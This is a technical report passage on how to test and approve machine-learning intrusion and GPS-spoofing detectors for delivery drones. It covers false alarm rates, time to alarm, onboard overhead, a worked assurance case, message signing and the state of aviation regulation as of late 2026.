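If a detector raises no false alarms in T hours of flight, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/T per hour, assuming that false alarms occur independently. Showing that the rate is below one per 100 hours therefore takes 300 hours without a false alarm. On a Tello, which flies for about 13 minutes per charge according to Hassler and colleagues, that would take almost 1,400 charges. An operator can collect the hours more easily by running the detector silently during ordinary missions.

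Published tests are often much shorter. *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, by Tufekci and Tunc, has at most two hours of flight data, from ten runs of each of five scenarios. Only one scenario is normal flight, so if the scenarios took equal time, there were at most 24 minutes of normal flying. Even zero false alarms in 24 minutes would be compatible with a true rate of seven an hour.

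### Measuring a whole mission

A detection rate per sample doesn't tell an operator where the drone will end up. Four other measures do more to answer that question:

- **Largest undetected deviation** is the greatest distance between the drone's true position and its intended one before an alarm, or by the end of the flight if there is none. The tester should report it for a stated flight time and threshold.
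- **Time to alarm** runs from the start of the attack to the first alarm. Attacks that never cause one need a separate count, because an average over detected attacks leaves them out.
- **Alarms per flight hour** counts false alarms on normal flights, with a continuous burst counted once.
- **Outcome after the failsafe acts** records whether the drone reached a safe state, and where.

The tester needs an independent record of the drone's true position, for example from ground cameras, because the telemetry may contain a false position supplied by the attacker. A simulator provides the true position automatically.

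Urbina and colleagues propose plotting the largest undetected deviation per unit of time against the average time between false alarms, with one point for each threshold. Of two detectors with equally frequent false alarms, the better one allows a smaller undetected deviation. In their tests on water acidity, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the acidity to a damaging level when the detector used a detailed model of the process, but less than three with either of two simpler models. A detection rate would not show this difference, because all of these attacks escaped detection.

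Time to alarm matters because an attack continues until the drone responds. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) reports that its detector caught all the slow attacks tested on one drone within 15 seconds, and all those on a ground rover within 18.5 seconds. In 15 seconds, an attack that moved the drone by 1 metre a second could shift it 15 metres. Park and Yoo simulated a drone swarm with that rate of drift, the only rate they tested. Under the best conditions, which included turning in formation and precise speed measurements, the alarm sounded after 1.5 seconds and 1.5 metres of drift.

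Even an instant alarm does not help if the response fails. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) tests a system that replaces a false altitude reading with a prediction from a physical model and then steers the drone back to a safe height. The paper reports how often recovery succeeds and how far the drone ends up from the centre of the safe region as sensor noise increases. Tests of a detector could use the same measures when the response is to land or return home.

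### False alarms per hour and per flight

A detector that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so even a false alarm rate of 0.1% means 36 false alarms an hour, or 12 in a 20-minute flight. Urbina and colleagues recommend reporting the expected time between false alarms instead, which in this example is 100 seconds.

The meaning of a published false positive rate therefore depends on how much flight time each decision covers. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines 44 rules with five anomaly detectors that vote, and reports detecting 93.84% of simulated faults with a false positive rate of 2.33%. That rate would mean about 840 false alarms an hour if each decision covered a tenth of a second, but only about 23 per 1,000 normal flights if each covered a whole flight.

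Suppose that a much better detector catches 99% of attacked flights and raises a false alarm on only 1% of normal ones. If one flight in 1,000 is attacked, then 100,000 flights would produce:

| | Flights | Flights with an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacked | 100 | 99 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. That share would rise to 50% if one flight in 100 were attacked and fall to 1% if one in 10,000 were. Ignoring how rare attacks are when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. In a test set where half of the flights are attacked, 99% of the same detector's alarms are real, so high precision on such a set doesn't show what share of an operator's alarms will be real.

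Limiting false alarms to 1% of flights is also demanding. A 20-minute flight contains 12,000 decisions, so if errors were independent, the false alarm rate per decision would have to be below one in a million. Datasets with a few thousand samples are too small to show that a detector meets this standard.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

One way to cut false alarms is to respond only after several consecutive samples raise an alarm. Take a detector with a 60% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate per sample, making ten decisions a second. This table shows the effect, first with independent false alarms and then with false alarms that come in bursts:

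| Alarms in a row required | Average time to detect an attack | False alarms an hour, independent | False alarms an hour, in bursts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 360 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 3.6 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.9 s | 0.04 | 29 |
| 5 | 3.0 s | 0.000004 | 24 |

Waiting for five alarms takes about three seconds and would reduce false alarms to one in 32 years if the errors were independent. That figure is unrealistic because the errors are correlated. A gust of wind lasts for many samples, and a detector that reads overlapping windows reuses much of the same data for each decision.

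In the last column, the overall false alarm rate is still 1%, but after one false alarm the next sample has a 90% chance of producing another. Bursts last a second on average, and each counts as one false alarm. Waiting for five alarms removes only a third of these bursts. To remove most of them, the detector would have to wait much longer than a typical burst lasts.

Waiting for several alarms in a row is especially harmful if the attacker uses evasion. The weakest detector in the Tello tests caught about 9% of evasive samples. At ten independent decisions a second, it would raise its first alarm after about one second on average, but three in a row would take two and a half minutes. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* similarly notes that methods delay the response when they have to collect a set number of samples before they can detect a change.

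Park and Yoo set their alarm threshold to give a false alarm in about 0.2% of ten-second windows, assuming that measurement errors were independent. When the simulated errors persisted for two seconds or more, 88% to 100% of normal windows raised an alarm. A version that accounted for persistence lowered the rate to between 0.05% and 0.35%, but it required knowing how long the errors lasted. When errors persisted for ten seconds or more, assuming twice the true duration raised the false alarm rate to between 27% and 61%.

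The correction also reduced detection. In straight flight, with the false transmitters 5 kilometres away, the swarm had detected 13% to 60% of attacked windows when errors were independent. With persistent errors, it detected at most 12%. It still detected every attack when it turned in formation and had precise speed measurements, because the turn changed the attack's effect within the window while the errors stayed much the same.

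A team can avoid assuming independence by setting the threshold on complete normal flights. It should run the detector through each flight in order, applying any rule about consecutive alarms, and choose a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms an hour. It should then check that number on flights from other days and in different weather. A threshold recalibrated for a new drone needs the same check.

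### What the drone does after an alarm

The right threshold depends on the response. A brief warning to the operator is cheap enough to tolerate some false alarms, but an emergency landing is not:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How it can fail in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | Takes attention, and frequent warnings teach the operator to ignore them | Jamming may block the warning, or the operator may react too late |
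| Hover | Uses battery and delays the mission | With false satellite positions, the drone may drift while trying to stay still |
| Return to launch | Ends the mission | The drone may follow a false position to the wrong place |
| Land | May put the drone on a road, in water or among people | Landing may be what the attacker wants |

In the example where 9% of alarms are real, there are about ten false alarms for each real one. Assuming that landing always prevents the harm from an attack, landing automatically is worthwhile only if an unanswered attack does at least ten times as much harm as an unnecessary landing. That may be true of a drone carrying medicine over open fields but not of one flying above a crowd, where the landing itself could injure someone.

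A response can also go wrong because of the drone's current state. In Chambers and colleagues' tests, the drone ignored a command to return during take-off and a command to land while hovering. GPS noise made it switch repeatedly between landing and taking off. The drone's developers found only one of the study's eight faults in 18 months of ordinary testing. Chambers and colleagues also describe a real crash in 2020, when a drone automatically left its position-holding mode because its GPS and compass signals were unreliable. The operator did not notice the change at first and lost control. Detector tests should therefore trigger each response during take-off, cruise, hovering and landing, and check what the operator sees.

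Attackers may benefit from causing false alarms. If every alarm makes the drone land, anyone who can cause an alarm can stop a delivery or bring the drone within reach without taking control of it. Repeated alarms may also lead the operator to raise the threshold or turn the detector off before a real attack. The detector by Tufekci and Tunc raises an alert and blocks suspicious commands, so a false alarm could make the drone ignore a genuine instruction to avoid another aircraft.

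A team can reduce these risks by using different thresholds for different responses. A weak sign of attack might prompt only a warning and a comparison with another sensor, while landing would require strong evidence from more than one source. Khanfor and colleagues suggest something similar for detectors that learn their responses by trial and error, where the drone would take cautious actions itself and humans would supervise stronger ones. Protections that do not rely on the detector, such as authenticated commands, leave fewer attacks for it to handle.

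### Running the detector on a drone

An onboard detector works without a radio link but has to run on the drone's own computer and battery. Islam and colleagues found that researchers rarely study lightweight detectors, and that strong results often come from ideal conditions without real-time limits.

Tufekci and Tunc provide some of the few measurements on suitable hardware. Their detector is a recurrent network that reads the last 20 MAVLink messages and makes a new decision every five messages. They ran it on two small computers that drones can carry:

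| | Raspberry Pi 4 | Jetson Nano |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to process a window | 20–25 ms | 8–12 ms |
| Processor cores in use | 3.5 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Power without the detector | 2.75 W | 3.22 W |
| Power with the detector, no attack | 5.07 W | 4.24 W |
| Power with the detector, denial of service | 6.02 W | 4.53 W |

The estimated time to detect an attack was 225 to 275 milliseconds. A drone flying at 12 metres a second covers about 3 metres in that time. Most of the delay comes from waiting for 20 messages, so a faster processor would barely shorten it. On a drone that sends only two messages a second, like the Tello, collecting 20 would take ten seconds.

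Using 3.5 cores would leave little room for navigation or obstacle avoidance on the Raspberry Pi. Tufekci and Tunc attribute the load to the Pi's lack of a dedicated machine-learning processor. But their network has only about 65,000 parameters, which take up a quarter of a megabyte, and each decision needs around 1.3 million multiplications, on a processor that can do billions a second. Much of the load therefore probably comes from the surrounding software, and a more efficient program might run the same detector on one core.

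Memory figures support the same conclusion. Gharami and Moni report that their detector used 831 megabytes when running on a processor, which is most of the memory on a one-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 4. A compressed version, which stores the network's numbers less precisely, used 834 megabytes. The network itself probably doesn't take up most of that memory, because compressing it would then have made a clear difference.

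How much the detector shortens a flight depends on the drone's size. A 1.5-kilogram drone that uses 150 watts to hover can fly for 20 minutes on a 50-watt-hour battery. If it already carries a Raspberry Pi, the detector's extra 2.3 watts shorten the flight by 18 seconds. If the team has to add the computer, its weight uses more power than its electronics do. Hovering power grows roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so carrying the extra 46 grams takes about 7 watts and running the computer takes another 5, which together shorten the flight by a minute and a half. On an 80-gram Tello, the same computer would weigh more than half as much as the drone, so the detector would have to run on the ground.

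These measurements do not show that the detector works well. Tufekci and Tunc report an accuracy of 98.08%, a precision of 96.20% and an F1 of 97.13%. An undertrained version had an accuracy of 80.77% and an F1 of 72.18%, the same as a program that always chose a class with 80.77% of the samples. If that was the largest class, the final detector's scores are the same as those of a detector that always mistook one other class, with 1.92% of the samples, for the largest and labelled everything else correctly. The final detector may therefore have missed one type of intrusion completely. Separate scores for each type would show whether it did.

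Overhead figures from a desktop computer are a poor substitute for measurements on flight hardware. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) measures message delays and memory use in a virtual machine on a 16-core computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. These measurements can show how much overhead one version of the software adds compared with another, but not whether either would run fast enough on a drone.

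The onboard test should also include the heaviest traffic that the drone's link can carry. The Raspberry Pi can process at most 40 to 50 windows a second, or 200 to 250 messages a second at one decision every five messages. A flood of 1,000 messages a second, the rate in the simulated UAV-CAS attacks, would require 200 windows a second, more than either computer can process. Unless the software skips some windows, the queue will grow and alarms will come increasingly late. After ten seconds of such a flood, the Raspberry Pi would still be working on messages from the first two and a half seconds.

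## Making the case for operational use

An operator has to approve the use of particular drones on particular routes, with people who will respond to the detector's alarms, but test results describe only the detector. The operator can't judge those results until it has decided how much will depend on the alarms.

### Three degrees of trust

An advisory alarm is extra information that the person watching the flight may ignore. An operator that trusts the detector more can oblige that person to act, for example by taking the drone off satellite navigation within 15 seconds. With an automatic failsafe, the drone lands or returns without waiting for anyone. Each row of this table also needs the evidence in the rows above it:

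| Use of the alarm | What has to be true | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The operation is safe enough without the detector, and alarms are rare enough for people to keep reading them | False alarms per flight hour on the operator's own drones, and a list of intrusions that nobody has tested |
| A person must act | The alarm sounds early enough for a person to prevent the harm | Detection rate and time to alarm on each platform, including evasion prepared against the final version, and timed drills with staff |
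| Automatic failsafe | An unnecessary response does little harm, even if an attacker provokes it | Tests of every response in every phase of flight, attempts to cause false alarms on purpose, and a much lower false alarm rate |

Operators can misjudge which kind of trust they have placed in a detector. They can check by asking whether they would fly the same missions with it switched off. If the alarm is labelled "advisory" but flights are allowed closer to houses because of it, the operator already relies on it.

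The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants the evidence for an AI system to increase with the risk and with how much people rely on the system. It suggests that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need its own approval if someone independently verifies all its output. EASA also warns that people may trust AI systems too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

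Approval can start with advisory functions, as a neural network for airliners shows. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a low-criticality function, at level D on a scale where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then agreed with Collins on the evidence that would show compliance.

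Using a detector to trigger automatic responses requires much more evidence than using it to alert a person. Suppose a delivery fleet flies 50 hours a day, or 18,250 hours a year, and its detector raises one false alarm per 100 flight hours. A person checking a screen can handle the resulting 183 false alarms a year. If every alarm caused a landing, the fleet would make an unnecessary landing about every two days.

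An operator that could tolerate only one false alarm a year would have to show a rate below one per 18,250 hours. That would take about 54,750 hours without a false alarm, or three years of flying by the whole fleet, which no operator can collect before approval. The operator could instead make the landing depend on a second, independent check. If that check wrongly agrees with 1% of false alarms, the rate of unnecessary landings falls to one per 10,000 hours, or about two a year. The real rate would be higher if a gust disturbed both checks.

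### A worked case: parcel delivery with two drones

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step, so that a reviewer can see which step is weak. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building such cases for machine learning, and Bezzecchi and colleagues list it among the influences on a forthcoming aviation standard. The example below is much smaller than a real case, and all its numbers are invented.

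An operator delivers parcels from a depot to surveyed landing pads at the edge of a town. It uses two drone models, a quadcopter running PX4 (model A) and a six-rotor drone running ArduPilot (model B). The drones of each model fly a combined 25 hours a day. A flight coordinator must act on every alarm. According to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the proposed US rules would create that role to monitor individual flights.

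The claim is that, in at least 85% of the covered attacks, the drone stays within 40 metres of its planned route. It holds only inside these limits:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Platforms | Models A and B, with the listed firmware, sensors, propellers and detector version |
| Flights | Daylight, wind up to 10 metres a second, parcels up to 1 kilogram, at most 15 minutes |
| Covered threat | GPS spoofing that pulls the drone away at up to 5 metres a second, with or without evasion |
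| Threats left to other protections | Jamming, false commands, a hacked ground station, physical tampering |
| Response to an alarm | The coordinator switches the drone to camera navigation, and it lands at the nearest surveyed pad |

The 40-metre limit determines how fast the detector has to be. The coordinator may take 15 seconds to respond and the drone another 4 to change its navigation, so if the attack moves the drone at v metres a second, the alarm must sound within

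40 / v − 19 seconds.

The detector has 61 seconds to raise the alarm at 0.5 metres a second, 21 seconds at 1 metre a second, and just under 10 seconds at 1.4 metres a second. Above 2.1 metres a second, the drone would pass the limit before the coordinator's response took effect, even if the alarm were instant. A better detector would not help at those speeds, so fast attacks need an automatic response.

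Very slow attacks are a different problem, because the detector may never notice them. A drift of 0.2 metres a second adds up to 180 metres over a 15-minute flight. The operator therefore divides the work among three protections:

| Drift caused by the attack | Protection | Farthest from the route |
|---|---|---:|
| Under 0.2 m/s | The camera corrects the position at a surveyed landmark at least every three minutes | 37 m |
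| 0.2 to 1.4 m/s | The detector raises an alarm and the coordinator acts | 40 m, if the alarm meets its deadline |
| 1.4 to 5 m/s | The drone stops using satellite positions if satellite and camera measurements of its movement over ten seconds differ by more than 8 metres | 34 m |

In this example, the two measurements can differ by up to 6 metres in normal flight, for instance above water, so the last rule can't be much stricter. The rule is certain to act once the attack has moved the drone 14 metres in ten seconds. Safety does depend on the detector for a range of drift speeds. If the detector misses a drift of 1.4 metres a second, the drone can be 250 metres off its route after three minutes, too far for the camera to recognise the next landmark.

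Each sub-claim then needs its own evidence:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds before its deadline | On each model, 59 closed-loop attacked flights without a late or missed alarm, using the attack that testers found hardest to detect, with some repeated on real drones | Someone may find a better attack, or the simulator may omit something important |
| The coordinator acts within 15 seconds | 59 unannounced drills across all shifts, none slower | Several drones may raise alarms at once |
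| The drone changes to camera navigation and lands safely | 59 tests on each model without a failure, covering take-off, cruise and descent | Fog, glare or snow may blind the camera |
| False alarms are rarer than one per 100 hours | 300 hours on each model without one | The hours may not include the worst weather |
| The other two protections work without the detector | The calculation above, and attacked flights with the detector switched off | Both depend on the same camera |

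Each set of 59 successes shows, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 5%. But the alarm, the coordinator and the drone must all succeed in the same attack, and their failure rates could add up to 15%, so the claim is a success rate of at least 85%. Claiming 95% would require limiting each failure rate to 1.7%, which takes 179 tests without a failure instead of 59. Even then, each limit would have its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three hold for one model would be at least 85%.

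A reviewer could reasonably reject this case. Letting up to 15% of attacks succeed may be acceptable over farmland but not beside a school, and every row of the protection table involves the camera. The operator might respond by adding a second position source or moving the routes, but should not simply describe the same evidence more confidently.

The case does not support approving a third drone model. Even if the operator had picked two platforms at random and found no failures, up to 78% of all platforms could still fail, according to the sample-size calculation used earlier.

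The operator should also decide in advance what would end the approval:

- A covered attack takes either model more than 40 metres off its route, in a test or in service.
- One model has 15 or more false alarms in a 30-day month. At one per 100 hours, chance alone would cause this about 1% of the time.
- A coordinator misses the 15-second limit in a drill, or starts to watch more drones than the drills covered.
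- Someone publishes an evasion method that works on a similar detector, and the operator has not tested it within 30 days.
- The drone, the detector or the routes change in a way that the case does not allow.

Instead of stopping all flights, the operator can return the alarm to advisory use and keep only the routes that would be acceptable without it, such as those over open fields.

### Protections that work if the detector fails

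The simplest way to help a detector is to prevent some of the attacks it would have to detect. MAVLink 2, the current version of the drone messaging protocol, lets senders sign their messages. Signing adds 13 bytes: a link number, a timestamp and a six-byte signature. The sender uses a standard one-way function to calculate the signature from a secret key, the message and the timestamp. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the signatures differ or the timestamp is older than that of the last message from the same source.

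An attacker without the key has one chance in 2⁴⁸ of guessing a signature. At 1,000 guesses a second, success would take about 8,900 years on average. The timestamp also defeats ordinary replay attacks, because a replayed command carries its original time. Signing therefore gives an operator good protection against false and replayed commands without any machine learning. The operator still has to check the settings, because a drone can be set to accept unsigned messages on some links, such as a USB cable.

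Signing does not encrypt messages, however, so an eavesdropper can still read the telemetry. It also has no effect on jamming or false satellite signals, which never pass through MAVLink. If the drone sets its clock from GPS, a spoofer might be able to push the clock forward until genuine commands look too old.

The most serious limit of message signing is that it can't stop an attacker who controls a component that has the key. All components share the same key, so a valid signature proves that the sender has it but not which component sent the message. An attacker who takes over the ground station, or an onboard computer that holds the key, can sign a command to land in the wrong place, and the flight controller will accept it. The attacker can also sign false telemetry, which then reaches a detector on the ground with a valid signature. Separate keys for separate links would limit the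 damage where the software supports them. So would a rule in the flight controller that lets the delivery computer report its status but not change the destination.

Satellite signals need different protection. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now offers signed navigation data, which lets a suitable receiver reject forged data. But an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which can mislead the receiver because it calculates its position from the signals' arrival times. The drone therefore also needs a way to find its position without satellites.

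Inertial sensors can fill this role only briefly. A constant accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. Cameras, radio beacons and terrain maps can work for longer, but each fails under different conditions. A camera system that regularly resets itself to the GPS position is not independent of GPS, because a slow spoofing attack will shift both positions together. If two sources disagree, the drone can't tell which is wrong, but with a third independent source it can follow the two that agree.

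Simple rules have an advantage over learned detectors because an engineer can calculate the most an attacker can do without breaking them. The 34 metres for fast drifts in the delivery example comes from this kind of calculation. An attacker who knows the rule can stay just inside it, so the operator has to check that the damage within the limit is tolerable. Some rules protect the operation without detecting anything. If the drone releases a parcel only when its camera detects a marker on the landing pad, a thief can divert it to a car park, but it will hover there without releasing the parcel.

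CSIS similarly recommends layers for collision avoidance, with drones having an independent way to detect other aircraft in case the other protections fail. The principle also applies to intrusions, as long as the layers don't share a weakness such as the single camera in the example.

Another approach is to build a controller that flies the drone acceptably during an attack, whether or not an alarm sounds. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. Because the drone's raw readings are unreliable during an attack, *ARMOR* first converts them into a compact estimate of the drone's physical state.

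Training has two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network estimates the state from sensor readings and from information about the attack that would be unavailable in flight, and the controller learns to fly from that estimate. In the second, a "student" network learns to produce the same estimates from past sensor readings alone. The student replaces the teacher when the drone flies.

Dash and colleagues report that ARMOR kept drones safer than conventional methods did and generalised better to attacks that were not in its training. It also took fewer resources to train because it did not need repeated rounds of adversarial training. These properties are useful in a second line of defence, since the drone would not have to wait for an alarm. But the student model has learned how one kind of drone's readings relate to its movement, so an operator would have to test it as they would a detector,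 both on a held-out platform and against attacks designed with knowledge of how it works. If ARMOR and the detector learned from the same simulated attacks, both may fail on the same new attack.

### After approval

The operator should begin with a silent trial, in which the detector runs on ordinary flights and records its alarms without showing them to anyone. At 25 flight hours a day, each model in the example needs 12 days to reach 300 hours. Twelve days in June would include no ice and few storms, so the trial should last until it has covered the weather in the approved limits. Someone also has to investigate each alarm before counting it as false, because it could be a real attack.

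Attacks are too rare for a silent trial to measure detection. The team can test detection by adding a recorded attack to a copy of the live telemetry and sending it to a second detector. This shows whether the detector still recognises the attack among current readings but, like any replay, it doesn't capture how the drone would react.

Counting alarms is a slow way to notice that something has changed once the detector is in use. The operator can instead record the highest score in each flight and set a warning level that 5% of normal flights exceeded during the trial. If each model makes 700 flights a week, about 35 of them should exceed that level. More than 52 or fewer than 18 would be unusual enough to investigate, although one windy week might explain a high count.

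A low alarm count matters as much as a high one. If an update changes the units of a reading, the detector may stop raising alarms, and this may go unnoticed because there are no false alarms for anyone to complain about. Playing a recorded attack through the system each morning would reveal the failure.

If the detector kept learning from each week's flights, an attacker could spoof the drone very slightly at first and a little more each week, until the detector treated the attack as normal. EASA's proposal would rule out this kind of learning. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the training industry, EASA says that it does not permit continuous learning during certified operations, and that developers must update models offline through a controlled and documented process.

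Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) explains that the FAA's proposal would require drone operators to report certain cybersecurity incidents within 96 hours of when they occur, not when the operator discovers them. Operators would therefore need to schedule regular reviews of their flight logs to find attacks that the detector missed. An operator that reviewed its logs weekly might not find an attack until the report was already three days late. Reviewing them at least every three days would leave a day to write the report.

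Reportable incidents include loss of control and unauthorised access to the aircraft, networks or data. An attack that the coordinator stopped in time might not qualify, but the operator should still record it, because near misses are among the few chances to learn how the detector performs against a real attacker.

The operator should also pay an independent team to attack the system at least once a year, and after any major change. The team needs a drone of each approved model, full knowledge of the detector, and permission to trigger false alarms as well as evade detection. Its report should go to whoever can withdraw the approval, and its fee should not depend on the result.

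Changes to the drone are harder to manage. For testing purposes, any firmware update creates a new platform. But if every update required the full set of tests, operators would put off installing security fixes. A graded scheme is more practical:

| Change | Retest before relying on the alarm |
|---|---|
| Firmware fix outside the estimator, controller and telemetry | The same simulated flights, normal and attacked, with the old and new versions, then a short silent trial |
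| Change to the estimator, controller tuning or message rate | All detection, evasion and false alarm tests on that model |
| New satellite receiver, IMU or camera | The same, including some tests with real signals |
| New propellers or battery, or heavier parcels | New normal flights and a sample of attacked ones, then the full tests if scores have shifted |
| New airframe | The complete case, as for a new drone |
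| Retrained detector or new threshold | All detection, evasion and false alarm tests on every approved model |
| New computer for the detector | The same inputs on both computers, then tests of speed under heavy traffic |
| New area or season | A silent trial |

If the developer says an update does not change the estimator, the comparison in the first row can test that claim. A clear difference in the detector's scores means the update belongs in the second row. EASA's guidance is similar for the hardware and software that run a model. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that any change to that hardware or software requires an analysis of which evidence still applies, and that earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

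### What regulators ask for

An operator looking for an official pass mark will find mostly drafts. In November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, responding to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking list unmanned aircraft manufacturers among those affected, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency invited comments from manned and unmanned aviation.

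The notice does not yet connect these specifications to the rules for particular kinds of aircraft. EASA told Halldale that a second notice would do this, but its September 2026 overview of its AI work lists no such notice. It is therefore still unclear what a small delivery drone would need. For now, European operators assess many higher-risk drone flights with a method called SORA, and EASA has added SORA version 2.5 to its official guidance.

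In June 2026, EASA also published a draft of Concept Paper Issue 03, the latest version of its technical guidance on AI, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, which ARMOR uses, and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. Advisory alarms would probably fall under EASA's Level 1, in which AI assists people, and an automatic landing under Level 2 or 3, depending on how far a person can intervene. Andrew Mitchell, who heads training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035, although it published guidance for that level in 2024.

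EASA expects developers to test robustness and to show that their data represent the conditions of use. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA's earlier concept papers include resistance to small input changes in robustness. They also say that this guidance focuses on supervised learning and does not yet fully cover unsupervised methods. An operator whose detector is an autoencoder trained only on normal flights should raise this gap with the authority early.

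In the United States, the main proposal is Part 108, which would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) lists package delivery among the intended uses. The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 but did not make its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

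The proposed version would require operators to have a cybersecurity policy and review it every year. Manufacturers would have to protect drones against "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", a term that covers malware but excludes jamming. Crowell & Moring note that the proposal sets goals without prescribing specific controls or a single standard for manufacturers. An operator could have a good policy on passwords and former employees' access and still use a detector that is easy to evade.

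In *Aviation manufacturing group advocates for risk-based cyber approaches*, Beard (2025) reports an aviation trade association's complaint that companies providing services to drone operators have the same duties regardless of the operation's risk. This matters in the delivery example because the same missed attack has different consequences over a field and over a school.

The draft European standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, addresses evasion most directly. CEN/CLC/JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, drew it up, and it went out for comment in May 2026. It covers cybersecurity for all kinds of high-risk AI systems, and others can use it voluntarily. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to evasion, on adversarial testing, on what testers should assume the attacker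 knows, on red teams, and on the events that trigger new tests.

It defines an "adversarial example" as an input with a small perturbation, while "model evasion" includes any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on certain inputs. A spoofer who waits for a windy day isn't adding a small perturbation to an input, so a drone operator should base its tests on model evasion. Developers may use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify this in their documentation.

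SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, a joint draft from two industry bodies, is the standard closest to the engineering of an onboard detector. In August 2025, SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December, along with a separate report on the information security of AI systems. A report on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

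Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version of ED-324 will cover only assurance levels C and D. It would therefore not help with an automatic response whose failure could be more serious than those levels cover. They also report the FAA's concern that the draft concentrates on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished product. The FAA has told industry that it expects evidence about the trained model itself, including its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data.

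| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Adversarial inputs | Small drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA NPA 2025-07 and Concept Paper Issue 03 | Proposals | As part of robustness and cyber threats | Within the rulemaking's reach, but awaiting the second notice |
| FAA Part 108 | Final rule under White House review | No specific duty in the summaries of the proposal | Yes, for flights beyond the operator's sight |
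| prEN 18282 | Draft | Yes, explicitly | If their AI counts as high-risk, or voluntarily |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft | Separate security report also in draft | Not specific to drones |

None of the regulators' own descriptions of these documents mentions a numerical test of how a detector performs on an unseen drone. The draft standard prEN 18282 has a clause on acceptance criteria, but it covers every kind of high-risk AI, so it is unlikely to set a detection rate for drone detectors. The nearest requirement is in EASA's concept papers, where the agency asks developers for what Bezzecchi and colleagues call "quantifiable generalization bounds" but does not set a value that those bounds must meet.

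A simple bound of this kind uses n independent test flights. With a chance δ of being wrong,

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 flights and δ = 5%, the true error is at most 3.9 percentage points above the measured one. This bound holds only for future flights from the same population as the test flights. A thousand flights by models A and B would be no evidence about model C, so an operator that wants to add model C has to set its own pass mark and test that drone.
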